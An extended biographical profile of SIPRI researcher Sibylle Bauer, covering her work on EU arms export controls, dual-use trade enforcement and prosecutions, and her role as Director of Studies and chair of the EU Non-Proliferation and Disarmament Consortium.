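# Sibylle Bauer: export-control specialist and Director of Studies at SIPRI

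## Who is Sibylle Bauer, and what did her early research ask?

Sibylle Bauer is a German political scientist who specialises in export controls, the rules that require a state's permission before certain goods, software or knowledge leave its territory. In 2003 she joined the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent organisation founded in 1966 and best known for its public data on arms transfers and military spending. She later ran its programme on dual-use and arms trade controls and is now its Director of Studies for Armament and Disarmament.

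Bauer's degrees in political science are a Diplom (the older German counterpart of a master's degree) from the Free University of Berlin and a joint doctorate from the Free University of Brussels (Université libre de Bruxelles, or ULB) and the Free University of Berlin, according to her SIPRI staff profile, *Dr Sibylle Bauer*. She completed her thesis in May 2003. Before SIPRI she was a researcher with the Institute for European Studies in Brussels, according to the author's note in *The European Union Code of Conduct on Arms Exports* (2004), a policy paper she wrote with her SIPRI colleague Mark Bromley. She had also co-ordinated a working group on arms transfers in the European Parliament for ISIS Europe, a Brussels organisation that tried to improve parliamentary scrutiny of defence policy. In mid-2003, when she chaired a session at the conference on which ISIS Europe's *Building an Integrated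 and Accountable European Security and Defence Policy* was based, she held a fellowship at the EU Institute for Security Studies. She joined SIPRI that August, according to Clingendael Spectator's *Sibylle Bauer*, and from 2005 spent much of her time on capacity building (training and legal help for states that are setting up or repairing their own controls).

No public record names her thesis supervisor. Eric Remacle, a professor at the ULB's Institute for European Studies, published with her in 2004, but the contributor notes in their joint volume list only his post, not any role in her thesis.

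### Arms, dual-use items and the Code of Conduct

EU law treats weapons and dual-use items differently. A dual-use item is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a precision machine tool. Its export falls under common EU rules that bind every member state, although national authorities still issue the licences. Schmitt (2001), in *A Common European Export Policy for Defence and Dual-Use Items*, dated the first common regime to 1995 and its replacement to 2000. Governments can also agree on standards for arms exports, but each one still decides for itself whether to allow a sale. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Arms export controls, European cooperative programmes and Strategic autonomy* (2026) traces this national responsibility to Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

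The EU Code of Conduct on Arms Exports, adopted in June 1998, was such an agreement. According to a working paper from Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy, BAKS (2018), the idea of closer co-ordination goes back to the late 1980s, after European states had armed both sides in the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 then showed that exported weapons could be used against the exporters' own forces. Bauer and Bromley also pointed to a commercial motive. Defence markets shrank after the cold war, competition grew, and a government that refused a sale on principle could expect a neighbour to take the order.

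The Code was a political commitment without legal force. Its core was a list of eight criteria for judging export licence applications. Under four of them, governments undertook to refuse any export that broke an international commitment such as a UN embargo, carried a clear risk of use for internal repression, would provoke or prolong an armed conflict, or carried a clear risk that the buyer would use it for aggression against another country. Under the other four, they were to weigh the security of the exporter and its allies, the buyer's record of international behaviour, the danger of diversion or re-export, and the burden on the buyer's economy. In Bauer and Bromley's view, the wording of the criteria for refusal left substantial room for interpretation, except on international commitments. The eight criteria also applied to dual-use goods when there were grounds to expect that the end-user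 would be the armed forces or internal security forces.

The procedure was more inventive than the criteria. A government that refused a licence had to tell all the others the details and its reasons. If another government then wanted to license an "essentially identical transaction" within three years, it first had to consult the government that had refused. It could still grant the licence, which officials call an undercut, but it had to give the refusing government a detailed explanation. These exchanges were confidential, and each government made its own final decision.

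Under the Code, each government was also to send its partners an annual report "in confidence", and a consolidated report was to go to the Council, where member governments meet. The Code did not require anyone to publish the consolidated report, but governments have published one since 1999, after pressure from the European Parliament and campaign groups and at the insistence of Finland, which then held the EU presidency.

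### Does a European policy escape its parliaments?

Bauer's thesis, *The europeanisation of arms export policies and its impact on democratic accountability* (2003), took up the concern that this arrangement could weaken democratic accountability. A minister who licenses arms exports answers, at least in principle, to a national parliament. Once ministries start agreeing on their approach in a Brussels working group, that parliament may no longer see how they reached a decision, and the European Parliament has no vote on the matter. But a ministry that has to explain itself to its European partners also leaves written records that parliaments can use.

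Both views came up at the conference in 2003. Wim van Eekelen, a Dutch senator, argued that more majority voting in EU foreign policy without a larger role for the European Parliament would make accountability "an illusion". In the session on arms exports that Bauer chaired, Roy Isbister of Saferworld, a campaign group, welcomed the convergence of national policies but warned that countries should not lose their existing accountability mechanisms if powers were transferred to the EU. Per Fischer, Denmark's delegate to the working group on arms exports, called the annual report an important source for the public and cautioned against overloading it.

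In *European Security*, Bauer (2003) asked whether the EU's "democratic deficit" applied to arms exports. She argued that the EU's 1998 Code of Conduct on Arms Exports had in practice made export policies more transparent and strengthened the role of parliament, although its text provided for neither public transparency nor parliamentary scrutiny.

That statement contains two claims, and the one about rising transparency is easier to support. The statistical tables grew from one page in the first annual report to more than thirty in the fourth, and most member states were publishing national reports of their own by 2004. Bauer and Bromley attributed the trend largely to peer pressure. Officials met regularly, saw what others disclosed and found it awkward to disclose less, and once every state published, none lost business by doing so. Bauer and Bromley thought the effect was strongest in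 countries with little tradition of openness and little pressure from their own parliaments.

The claim about parliaments is harder to sustain. A published report gives members of parliament something to ask about, but it does not give them a vote or even timely knowledge, since in 2004 the data came out up to two years after governments had issued the licences. A later conference paper, *The Europeanisation of Arms Export Policies in the EU*, compared Germany, Britain and Sweden on almost exactly Bauer's question. It found a substantial gain in transparency across the EU but little effect on parliamentary scrutiny. That seems the sounder verdict, although Bauer was right if an "enhanced role" means only better-informed questions.

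Her other publications from this period address the same problem. In 2001 she wrote about the Europeanisation of arms export policies for a French yearbook and, with R. Winks, about the institutions for European co-operation in armaments. Her chapter on the role of parliaments appeared in *Europe and the Global Arms Agenda* (2004), which Remacle co-edited. She and Remacle also wrote a chapter for Tonra and Christiansen's *Rethinking European Union Foreign Policy* (2004), which presented arms export control as a case of "multi-level foreign policy", meaning policy shaped in national capitals and EU bodies at once. The editors wanted to apply foreign policy analysis and the theory of European integration to the EU's external relations. Arms exports suit that purpose well because the EU had no power to decide licences, but every national licensing office now worked with its neighbours' refusals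 on file.

SIPRI announced a book by Bauer, *European Arms Export Policies and Democratic Accountability*, as forthcoming in 2004. One library catalogue lists it, but with no year and with her surname misspelt, so the entry is weak evidence that the book was published.

### The 2004 study of the annual report

In their policy paper, Bauer and Bromley approached accountability as a practical question, asking whether anybody could tell from the published figures if a government was keeping to the Code. They surveyed all 25 member states about how they collected their data and printed detailed entries for 18. The Dutch foreign ministry supported the work, and national officials commented on a draft at a seminar in Brussels. The paper therefore relies heavily on what governments chose to report about themselves, which if anything makes its unflattering findings more credible.

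Many of the figures were missing. Governments had agreed to give the value of both the licences they granted and the arms they exported, because a licence does not always lead to a delivery. Only Belgium, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden consistently gave both figures in the third, fourth and fifth reports.

The figures that existed often measured different things. France reported €11.4 billion for licences granted in 2002, but this was the value of permissions to negotiate. Britain's licence figures had included dual-use goods. Britain also issued "open" licences, which cover repeated shipments and have no stated value. It required no licence for sales under government-to-government agreements, including its very large deals with Saudi Arabia. Germany put a maximum value on its collective licences but left them out of the figures it sent to the EU.

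Data on actual exports had a deeper fault because several countries took them from customs records, which classify goods under more than 10,500 codes by what an item is, not by who will use it. Tanks are easy to find in such records, but a radio, helicopter or rifle could be civilian or military. British customs put the country's arms exports in 2002 at £942 million, while a defence ministry survey that added industry figures put them at £4,120 million. Bauer and Bromley noted that the survey included services such as training, which the EU's list of military equipment does not cover, and that when statisticians added 22 doubtful customs codes, these accounted for only about £300 million of the gap.

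Even if governments had recorded the value of their exports perfectly, readers could have learned little from the figures about the things the Code was meant to prevent. The same sum might buy one vehicle or a thousand machine guns. To judge the risk of repression, one needs to know what the equipment is and whether the police, the army or somebody else will receive it. Britain, for example, had issued an open licence for exports to countries including Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, but the goods were for American forces. Financial data help mainly with the criterion on the buyer's economy, which governments had invoked least. If governments could publish only one or the other, Bauer and Bromley preferred descriptions and quantities to values.

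They also found that outsiders could not judge the rule on undercutting. Governments reported initiating 68 consultations in 2002 but receiving only 48, so they evidently disagreed about what counted as a consultation. The annual report did not give the outcomes, so nobody outside the ministries could say whether the Code had stopped any undercutting. Even the number of undercuts would be misleading, because exporters may not apply where they expect a refusal.

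The paper made seven recommendations. Five were for the short term:

- common reporting requirements, with values for both licences and exports and the type of recipient;
- national control lists compatible with the EU's military list, and a single way of reporting open licences and goods for re-export;
- licence details for customs officers, and customs codes that fit military goods better;
- a legal duty on companies to report what they export;
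- a gradual move across the EU from customs data to company data.

The other two were more ambitious. Governments should publish the quantity and description of the arms, the type of end-user and the final destination of anything due for re-export. If that was too much detail for every sale, they could publish only the value of trade within the EU and give the full detail for exports outside it.

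The concern with re-export came from the thesis, where Bauer had pointed out that governments generally report a component under the country that buys it, even when that country builds it into a weapon for somebody else. British Tornado aircraft for Saudi Arabia carried German guns and Swedish equipment. Britain licensed cockpit displays to the United States for F-16 aircraft bound for Israel. Members of parliament could not tell from the tables where such parts ended up.

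### From the Code to the Common Position

On 8 December 2008 the EU replaced the Code with Common Position 2008/944, which is legally binding and keeps the eight criteria. Cops, in *Strengthening EU arms export controls through increased information exchange*, calls it the provisional end of a process that began with the first common criteria in 1991–92. Member governments still make their own export decisions. SIPRI researcher Maletta (2025) writes in the policy brief *ReArm Europe* that they still interpret the criteria differently, with some halting or restricting arms exports to Saudi Arabia over the war in Yemen while others went on selling.

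The problems with the data have also persisted. Bauer returned to reporting and scrutiny in a paper for the European Parliament (Bauer, Bromley and Maletta, 2017). In *Transparency and Reporting on Arms Exports within and from the EU*, Stewart (2020) found that the EU report lagged behind many national ones and that member states still interpreted "licensed value" and "actual exports" inconsistently. His main recommendation was perhaps to harmonise those two categories, which was much the same as what Bauer and Bromley had asked for sixteen years earlier. But he expected a planned searchable database to make the report considerably easier to use.

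The latest review of the Common Position ended in April 2025, and part of it would have pleased her younger self. Governments now have to consider whether exported arms might facilitate serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, as well as whether the buyer might commit them directly. But the review also dealt with jointly produced weapons, as the EU wants its defence industries to work together and produce more. Governments added optional mechanisms to the User's Guide, which has no legal force. Under one of them, a state that supplies components would treat the country of final assembly as the final destination and ask for no re-export guarantees. Only the assembling state would then judge the sale of the finished weapon against the criteria.

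Maletta warns that this could concentrate control in the few countries with large defence industries and leave smaller suppliers less chance to object. The effect on parliaments would be close to what Bauer worried about in her thesis. Members of parliament in a country that makes engines or gun sights could still question their own ministers, but those ministers would no longer have decided where the weapon went.

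## What did she do on dual-use and arms trade controls at SIPRI?

In her doctorate, Bauer had asked whether parliaments could follow what licensing ministries were doing. From about 2005 she worked mainly on the more basic question of whether a government that has export controls on paper can stop a shipment it objects to. She trained officials and studied what happened when cases reached court.

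### Capacity building from 2005

Bauer specialised in the enforcement of export controls and the law behind it, with projects in Europe and South East Asia. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, lists enforcement among the parts of a control system, along with a control list, a licensing system and criteria for judging applications. International agreements shape the control list, but no detailed international standards exist for enforcement.

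SIPRI did the original scoping study for the EU's own programme of this kind, according to Bauer and Bromley's *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (2019). Germany's licensing office, BAFA, then ran the programme for ten years with lawyers, licensing officers and enforcement staff from across the EU. A consortium led by the French agency Expertise France took over in September 2015. By 2019, only the United States had a larger programme.

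One example of Bauer's work is a two-day seminar in Kuala Lumpur, which Malaysia's trade ministry hosted with an EU programme on dual-use controls. SIPRI reported that licensing officers, investigators and prosecutors came from five South East Asian countries, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom to compare how they handled offences. Bauer gave an overview of the field and a talk on why prosecutions are difficult. The mix of professions was probably the seminar's most useful feature, because many of the cases she later wrote about went wrong when one office had to rely on another's paperwork.

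It is hard to measure whether such training works, but Bauer (2013) described one case in its favour in *WMD-related Dual-use Trade Control Offences in the European Union*. In 2006 a British trader sent gyrocompasses, navigation instruments that can also be used in missiles, to a company in Malta. The transfer needed no licence because it stayed inside the EU. The Maltese company then filed papers to export them to Iran. A customs officer who had just had training on dual-use goods found this suspicious, inspected the consignment and asked British officials, who told him that the instruments were on the EU's control list. Malta refused a licence. The trader still got two of the instruments to Iran through Norway, but British investigators stopped the rest and found evidence of six earlier exports. The trader went to prison for 18 months.

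In 2019 Bauer and Bromley found no sustained effort to build export control skills within the EU itself, and too few officials with enforcement experience who could teach abroad. Bauer also applied the lessons of dual-use training to conventional arms in a SIPRI paper of March 2013. She and Bromley wrote a paper in May 2015 on assistance under the Arms Trade Treaty, which is listed by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.

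By July 2013 she was director of SIPRI's Dual-use and Arms Trade Control Programme, though SIPRI's staff profile gives no dates for the post. Bromley was her co-director in March 2016, when they wrote about reform of the EU rules in *The Dual-use Export Control Policy Review* (Bauer and Bromley, 2016). She became Director of Studies that October, but the European Parliament's *Implementation of the EU arms export control system* (2017), the programme for a workshop on 12 April, still listed her as Programme Director, as did SIPRI's news item about the event. Either she held both posts for a while or these sources used her old title. Bromley was running the SIPRI programme by December 2019.

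### An unlisted machine tool

An example makes her studies of enforcement easier to follow. Suppose a European company gets an order for a machine tool slightly less precise than the models on the EU's control list. The buyer is a trading firm, but an intelligence service believes the machine will end up at a missile factory. Under the list alone, the company needs no licence.

The catch-all control is meant for this situation and requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or is told of a forbidden end-use (what the recipient will do with the item). Under the EU regulation of 2009, the forbidden end-uses were weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military uses in a country under an arms embargo, and spare parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter who knew of such a use had to notify the authorities, who then decided whether to require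 a licence. Member states could extend that duty to exporters who had reason to suspect such a use.

So somebody has to warn the company, and the warning may later be needed as evidence. Prosecutors have had trouble proving that a letter arrived. They may also be unable to show that the right person at the company read it, or its wording may be too vague. In a German case about valves for Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak, BAFA had only sent the main defendant informal letters and telephoned him. He said he had received no relevant enquiries, although he had already signed supply contracts. At the trial, the defendants objected that BAFA had never sent a formal notice. The Federal Court of Justice decided that the informal warnings were enough.

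If the company applies for a licence, officials can refuse it. But a catch-all notice applies only in the country that issued it, and the machine can move freely to another member state and be exported from there. Governments tell each other about refusals, as they do for arms, but do not use the system to flag a troublesome exporter. The Dutch government refused licences to Euroturbine, a supplier of gas turbines, for parts bound for Iran, and sent it a catch-all notice in February 2009. The company went on supplying Iran through shell companies in five countries, two of them in the EU. In 2014 Spanish police arrested four people over two metal-forming machines that could make missile shells or parts for uranium centrifuges. The machines had been sent from Britain to Spain to hide that they were meant for Iran.

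Customs officers are the next safeguard. Most consignments stay in sealed containers that no officer sees, and customs services focus mostly on imports and revenue. Officers pick out suspicious shipments by looking at the goods, the buyer, the route and any earlier refusal or catch-all decision. For an unlisted machine, they depend heavily on the licensing office passing on its notice. Software cannot do all of this work, and simplified customs declarations leave officers less time to look. In an essay on enforcement, Bauer wrote that the individual officer needs information, backing, incentive, resources and a legal basis to act.

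Some countries do not treat an attempted export as an offence, so stopping the machine there may leave investigators with nothing to charge. They could instead let it go and follow it, which may expose the rest of the network but risks losing the machine. Britain and Germany avoid this dilemma by making the attempt a crime. Evidence of the end-use is usually abroad, and the country with the weapons programme is very unlikely to supply it. Tracing Euroturbine's deals took so long that the trial began eight years after the arrests.

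A prosecutor may have to prove what the goods were for and what the exporter knew. In 2009 a Frankfurt court convicted a man over high-speed cameras and special detonators for Iran, but it dismissed some charges because it could not establish that Iran had a nuclear weapon programme. The British firm A. M. Castle shipped aluminium to Pakistan in 2001 after the government had refused it a licence. The middleman had not exported anything, and nobody could prove that the salesman had seen the refusal letter. The managing director had received the letter, but he was not the exporter. That left a strict liability offence, which requires no proof of knowledge, and the company paid a £1,000 fine plus costs.

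None of this tells us how often each step fails. The cases come from exports that somebody noticed.

### Penalties and prosecutions in 2013

Bauer's interest in the courts went back several years. In 2006 the Quadripartite Committee, through which four House of Commons committees jointly examined arms exports, recommended that British customs look at how EU countries could learn from each other's prosecutions. Bauer and Anna Wetter gave the committee a background paper on the subject, *Comparing Sanctions and Prosecutions Related to Export Control Violations in the EU* (2007). Wetter, a Swedish lawyer, was mainly responsible for SIPRI's conferences on investigating and prosecuting export offences, and later wrote SIPRI's book on enforcing the EU's dual-use rules.

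The 2013 study, which Bauer wrote alone, covered offences connected with weapons of mass destruction. She compared national laws, read court rulings and corresponded with officials. She relied on EU surveys from 2005 and 2006 for several of the maximum penalties. The longest prison term for export control violations was 15 years in Germany, 10 in Britain (14 for nuclear offences), 6 in the Netherlands and Sweden, and 12 months in Ireland. Austria allowed life imprisonment for contributing to a nuclear weapon whose use killed people.

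These figures are less comparable than they look because prosecutors in different countries use different laws. Prosecutors often use customs legislation in Britain and a law on economic offences in the Netherlands. When Dutch prosecutors pursued a man who had supplied chemicals for Saddam Hussein's attacks on Iraqi Kurds, they charged him with genocide and crimes against humanity, because the exports had not broken trade law at the time. The courts acquitted him of genocide but convicted him under a law on wartime crimes.

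Actual sentences were usually far below the maximum. Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who knew the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan from their student days, exported dual-use goods to Pakistan for more than 20 years without ever applying for a licence. After a second investigation, begun in 2001, an appeal court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, eight of them suspended, and fined him €135,000. Investigators had lacked experience, the prosecutor had changed several times, and the licensing authority had made procedural errors. A German who sent missile-grade graphite to Iran through Turkey, declaring it as a lower grade, was sentenced to six years.

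Bauer thought that making penalties uniform across the EU was unfeasible under EU law as it stood and perhaps undesirable, since penalties have to fit each country's legal system. She took seriously the concern that smugglers would choose the most lenient country, but thought it difficult to prove and noted that smugglers also value good ports and airports.

She also argued that a failed prosecution does not necessarily mean export controls have failed. British authorities once stopped a shipment of carbon fibre for Iran and charged the agent, who said it was for tennis rackets. The court acquitted him, but the carbon fibre never left Britain. *Controls on security-related international transfers* (Anthony, Bauer and Wetter 2008) similarly describes export controls as preventive measures. I am wary of taking this argument too far, because a smuggler who loses only the cargo can try again,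 as the gyrocompass trader did.

Her 17 recommendations were mostly about people and information. She wanted an EU working group on enforcement, a database of prosecutions, new surveys of penalties, and more money and training for enforcement officials. The study's weakest part is its choice of cases. All nine came before British, German or Dutch courts at some stage, so they are weak evidence about countries that seldom prosecute.

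### What had changed by 2019

Bauer's 2019 report with Bromley covered arms as well as dual-use items and used input from more practitioners. It drew on two technical papers and a Stockholm workshop for licensing officials, customs officers and prosecutors. The US State Department funded the report. Its seven case studies include ones from Spain, Italy and Belgium.

Penalties now ranged from 30 years in prison in France to three in Cyprus, while Slovakia had no prison sentences for these offences. Bauer and Bromley had a new European Commission survey, and the earlier figures were old, so the difference does not mean that the law had changed that much in six years. In 2013 Bauer had written that British courts do not admit intelligence as evidence. In the 2019 report, she and Bromley wrote that the courts can admit it, sometimes under special procedures, and that the ban applies to intercepted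 communications.

Technology had made export controls harder to enforce, because a company can email a design for a controlled item, leaving customs nothing to inspect at the border. Bauer and Bromley knew of no EU country that had prosecuted such a transfer. They recommended auditing companies and using specialists who can search log files and emails. Sanctions had also become more complicated, especially those on Russia from 2014, but most governments had not assigned more staff to enforcement.

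The two authors saw more room than Bauer had for harmonising penalties, although they thought governments would gain more in the short term by copying what worked elsewhere. Much of the rest concerned problems unresolved since 2013. The EU still had no forum for enforcement officials and no central database of violations. The Commission's latest figures, for 2017, showed 120 recorded breaches, 130 administrative penalties and two criminal ones.

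SIPRI presented the report to the EU's working party on dual-use goods in January 2020. In a polite and rather limited reply, *Comments regarding the SIPRI report* (2020), the Council of the EU said that governments could discuss harmonising penalties in a new Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, but that penalties remained a national matter. Bauer and Bromley had also wanted governments to report every case of unlicensed dual-use trade, including those they prosecuted under sanctions or customs law. The Council said that the Dual-Use Regulation could not require this and left governments to discuss in the new forum how much to share.

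Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine then did more for harmonisation than any of these papers. The EU added sanctions violations to its list of EU crimes, and a new directive requires member states to punish them with effective and proportionate criminal penalties (Hansen 2024). So common standards became feasible after all, at least for sanctions. Bauer's emphasis on people and resources has held up better. *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia*, by the campaign coalition B4Ukraine, cites journalists who counted only eight custodial sentences across Europe for Russia-related sanctions crimes since 2022.

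### The review of the EU's dual-use rules

Bauer was also involved in the long revision, begun in 2011, of the 2009 regulation. In January 2015 the European Commission hired SIPRI and the consultancy Ecorys to collect data on what the existing controls cost and what reform might do. Bauer led the project, according to SIPRI. Part of the difficulty was that customs codes do not identify dual-use goods, a problem familiar from her work on arms exports. SIPRI's final report compared the value of Denmark's licensed exports with the value of all Danish exports under "dual-use related" codes.

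The 2016 paper with Bromley analysed the options before the Commission made its proposal. Its subtitle named security, trade and academic freedom as the interests to balance. On security, the boldest idea was to control surveillance technology and consider harm to people as well as the spread of weapons, an approach officials called "human security". SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* pointed out that this could extend the rules beyond the old division between civilian and military use to equipment for police and intelligence agencies. On trade, the options included easier procedures for exporters and more consistent decisions across the EU.

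Export controls affect academic freedom because they cover knowledge as well as machines. "Basic scientific research" is exempt, but governments disagree about what that means. BAFA's guidance exempts it because the German constitution protects freedom of research. In 2013 a Dutch court interpreted the exemption more narrowly in a case about the virologist Ron Fouchier's wish to publish his work, reasoning that the regulation is meant to prevent proliferation.

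The EU's 2021 regulation took up several of these options. It has a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations, much like the one for the machine tool. Bauer has since suggested end-use controls for autonomous weapons too. The regulation also sets up the enforcement forum and adds general licences that spare exporters some individual applications. It leaves licensing decisions and penalties to member states. On research, the 2020 Council paper said only that experts were working on clearer interpretations. The Commission and many others were discussing the same ideas as the 2016 paper, so the overlap does not show that the paper led to these changes.

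### Advice for companies and the European Parliament

Some exporters break the rules because they do not understand them. In *Challenges and Good Practices* (2017), Bauer, Brockmann, Bromley and Giovanna Maletta examined the problem from the exporters' perspective. They gathered information from compliance officers, industry associations and licensing authorities in 14 EU states and one other European country. They identified which sectors the controls affect and separated the difficulties specific to one sector from those common to all of them.

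In April 2017 Bauer returned to arms exports at a workshop for the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. She spoke for half an hour and took questions for nearly an hour. According to European Sources Online, a documentation service, she covered how governments apply the eight criteria for arms exports and how to get them to meet their reporting obligations. She, Bromley and Maletta wrote the Parliament's accompanying paper, *The implementation of the EU arms export control system* (2017).

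Bodil Valero, the Swedish Green member who had initiated the workshop, was also the Parliament's rapporteur on arms exports. That September, according to the European Parliament's *EU arms export control needs a "face lift"*, members asked for faster and fuller reporting, a searchable database and checks on weapons after delivery. Valero had certainly heard Bauer's advice, but it is impossible to say how much of it went into those demands. The subcommittee invited Bauer back in June 2018, this time with Maletta, to discuss how the common rules on arms exports should develop.

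## What has she directed and chaired since 2016?

Bauer became SIPRI's Director of Studies for Armament and Disarmament on 1 October 2016, according to *Talking export controls with Dr. Sibylle Bauer* (2017), an article in the trade journal WorldECR. In February 2017 she was still directing the Dual-use and Arms Trade Control Programme, so she did both jobs for at least a few months.

According to SIPRI, in the new post she oversees its research on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, dual-use and arms trade controls, emerging technologies, arms production, arms transfers and military spending. But nearly all the outside publications on her SIPRI profile are about arms exports or export controls, and none is about nuclear arsenals or military budgets.

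### What a director of studies does

SIPRI has three research areas: armament and disarmament; conflict, peace and security; and peace and development. Each has its own Director of Studies, who sits on the institute's senior management team. SIPRI's job notices for the two posts other than Bauer's are the best guide to what these directors do. *Senior Researcher and Director of Studies, Conflicts and Peace*, from October 2017, lists duties that include leading a group of research programmes, checking that proposals have proper budgets, mentoring staff and assessing their performance. *Senior Researcher and Director of Studies, Peace and Development*, published two years later, puts more weight on research strategy and on the pace and quality of publications.

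SIPRI also expects its directors to remain active researchers, and it acknowledges in both notices that they will have to balance research with management. Bauer's duties may differ in detail from those in the notices. Her contract probably differs too, because the contracts in the notices last two years and can be extended to six, and she has been in her post for ten.

Bauer's work includes hiring. When SIPRI wanted a new head for its research on arms transfers, its *Senior Researcher and Programme Director, Arms Transfer Programme* (2022) listed her as the contact for enquiries. Mathew George started the job in May 2023.

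Other people do most of the research. Programme directors supervise the assistants who collect data and check facts, according to SIPRI's *Research Assistant, Armament and Disarmament* (2026). In the peace and development area, a senior researcher designs and carries out studies and reports to the Director of Studies, according to SIPRI's *Job Description* for that post. If Bauer's area works in much the same way, she is responsible for ensuring that the nuclear researchers have money, staff and a sensible plan, but the people named on the publications deserve the credit for the findings.

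Bauer's position also affects how much weight to give some of the evidence about her. In a 2025 policy brief, Maletta raised a worry close to the one in Bauer's thesis. Maletta may well be right, but she is not an independent source, because she works in Bauer's area and has written with her.

On 9 June 2026 Bauer helped launch *SIPRI Yearbook 2026*, the institute's annual survey of armaments and security, at an open meeting of the Swedish Parliament's foreign affairs committee. According to SIPRI (2026), she and her colleagues Vincent Boulanin and Nivedita Raju joined SIPRI's Director, Karim Haggag, to discuss nuclear arms control, military uses of AI and the role of space in warfare. One of the book's main findings was that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power.

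### The programmes and their heads

Five programmes cover most of Bauer's area. An undated staff list from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, includes their directors.

| Programme | Director | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Transfers | Mathew George | The international arms trade |
| Military Expenditure and Arms Production | Nan Tian | Military budgets and the arms industry |
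| Dual-use and Arms Trade Control | Mark Bromley | Rules on trade in arms and dual-use items |
| Governance of Artificial Intelligence | Vincent Boulanin | Military AI and autonomous weapons |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction | Wilfred Wan | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |

Maletta also appears in the same list as acting director of the dual-use programme, presumably because she stood in for Bromley. He was its director in September 2025, when he chaired a session at a meeting of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025).

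Most of the AI programme's work is on military uses. Boulanin studies autonomy in weapon systems. Laura Bruun works on how autonomous weapons affect compliance with the laws of war, and Alexander Blanchard on how organisations govern military AI. Jules Palayer works on broader subjects, including AI regulation and responsible innovation.

SIPRI's subjects do not fit neatly into these programmes. SIPRI's *Weapons of mass destruction* covers space security and missiles as well as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Emerging military and security technologies* includes AI, biotechnology, 3D printing and quantum technologies, but Kolja Brockmann, who specialises in 3D printing, belongs to the export control programme. Someone has to handle questions that involve two programmes. If AI made biological weapons easier to develop, for instance, that would concern both Boulanin's programme and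 Wan's, and Bauer is the first person above them who is responsible for both.

### The EU consortium

Bauer also chairs the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a group of six institutes that coordinates an EU-funded network of think tanks on weapons proliferation and disarmament. The EU's member governments created the network on 26 July 2010, through *Council Decision 2010/430/CFSP*, to support the EU's December 2003 strategy against weapons of mass destruction.

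The Council of the European Union gave the practical work to four institutes: the Foundation for Strategic Research (FRS) in France, the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, the International Institute for Strategic Studies and SIPRI. IAI, the Italian institute, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation joined later. The network's original title mentioned only non-proliferation, but its work now also covers disarmament and conventional weapons, including small arms. By November 2025 the network had 120 member institutions.

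The EU pays the consortium's full costs. The Council of the European Union justified this on the grounds that the consortium owes its existence to the EU and has no money of its own or legal authority to raise any. Phase IV of the funding was due to end in May 2025, and that month *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/889* (2025) provided for Phase V.

The coordinating body of this network of "independent" think tanks therefore depends on one funder, whose policies the members study. The member institutes can raise money elsewhere, as SIPRI did when the US State Department paid for Bauer and Bromley's 2019 report. But the Council also wrote that the network combines almost all the non-governmental expertise on these subjects in the EU, which leaves few outside experts to criticise how it works.

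The consortium has published criticism of the EU, which is some evidence that the funding does not silence people. Speakers at its 2023 conference complained that internal differences made the EU look confused and weak, and a year later others criticised the EU's lack of a unified arms control policy. These complaints are fairly safe, since EU officials make them too.

IAI organises its best-known activity, an annual conference in Brussels that began in 2012. FRS organises a smaller consultative meeting each September. On the first day of the 2025 meeting, Stephan Klement, the EU's special envoy for disarmament and non-proliferation, gave the opening and closing remarks, and experts discussed missile defence, space, South Asia and the diversion of weapons in Syria. Bauer attended the 2026 meeting, according to SIPRI (2026). Its subjects included nuclear testing and intangible transfers of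 military technology. She and Bromley had described such transfers in 2019 as a problem for enforcement.

The consortium also tries to bring younger people into the field through a workshop, a mentorship programme and internships. At the 2025 workshop, eight early-career researchers presented proposals and received comments from senior scholars and officials. Brockmann came to SIPRI as a consortium intern in 2017 and helped Bauer write the study of exporters' difficulties that year. In November 2026 he chaired a panel at the annual conference. His career is the kind of result the consortium wants, although one case proves little about the scheme as a whole.

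### What she has said as chair

SIPRI calls Bauer the current chair but does not say when she took over. She was chair by 4 December 2023, when she helped open the twelfth annual conference. Herrera reported in *The Twelfth European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference* that more than 400 experts from over 50 countries took part, some of them online.

In her welcome, she mostly explained what the consortium is for. She thanked the EU for its support and described the network as a link between universities and policy research that includes natural scientists and technical experts as well as social scientists. She said its task was to encourage dialogue on political and security questions and to build expertise in think tanks and governments, in Europe and beyond.

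In her closing remarks, she said the world was in "full crisis mode" because of wars and tensions between the great powers, but that she had heard less lamenting at the conference than one might expect and much willingness to solve problems. She wanted people to listen to different perspectives, think critically and get to the facts amid so much misinformation, and she thought this made disarmament education more important. She also committed the consortium to keep bringing together researchers and policymakers, and natural and social scientists.

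Brusasca reports in *The Thirteenth European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference* that the 2024 conference drew over 600 experts from more than 60 countries, again including those online. Bauer closed it by calling for collective action and for dialogue between generations. She singled out the workshop and the mentorship programme as sources of new ideas.

In November 2025, 240 experts from 55 countries attended the conference in person. The figures for the two earlier years are not directly comparable because they include online participants. Castelli summarised Bauer's closing remarks in *The Fourteenth European Union Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference*. They had more of an argument than those of 2024. Bauer said that people in the field now talked less about peace than about war or deterrence, and that new terms had appeared, including "rearmament" and "AI hallucinating".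 She thought experts needed to rethink and clarify their concepts. In a shorter account of the same speech, Castelli wrote that Bauer saw the change in vocabulary as a sign that confrontation and coercion were becoming normal at the expense of cooperation.

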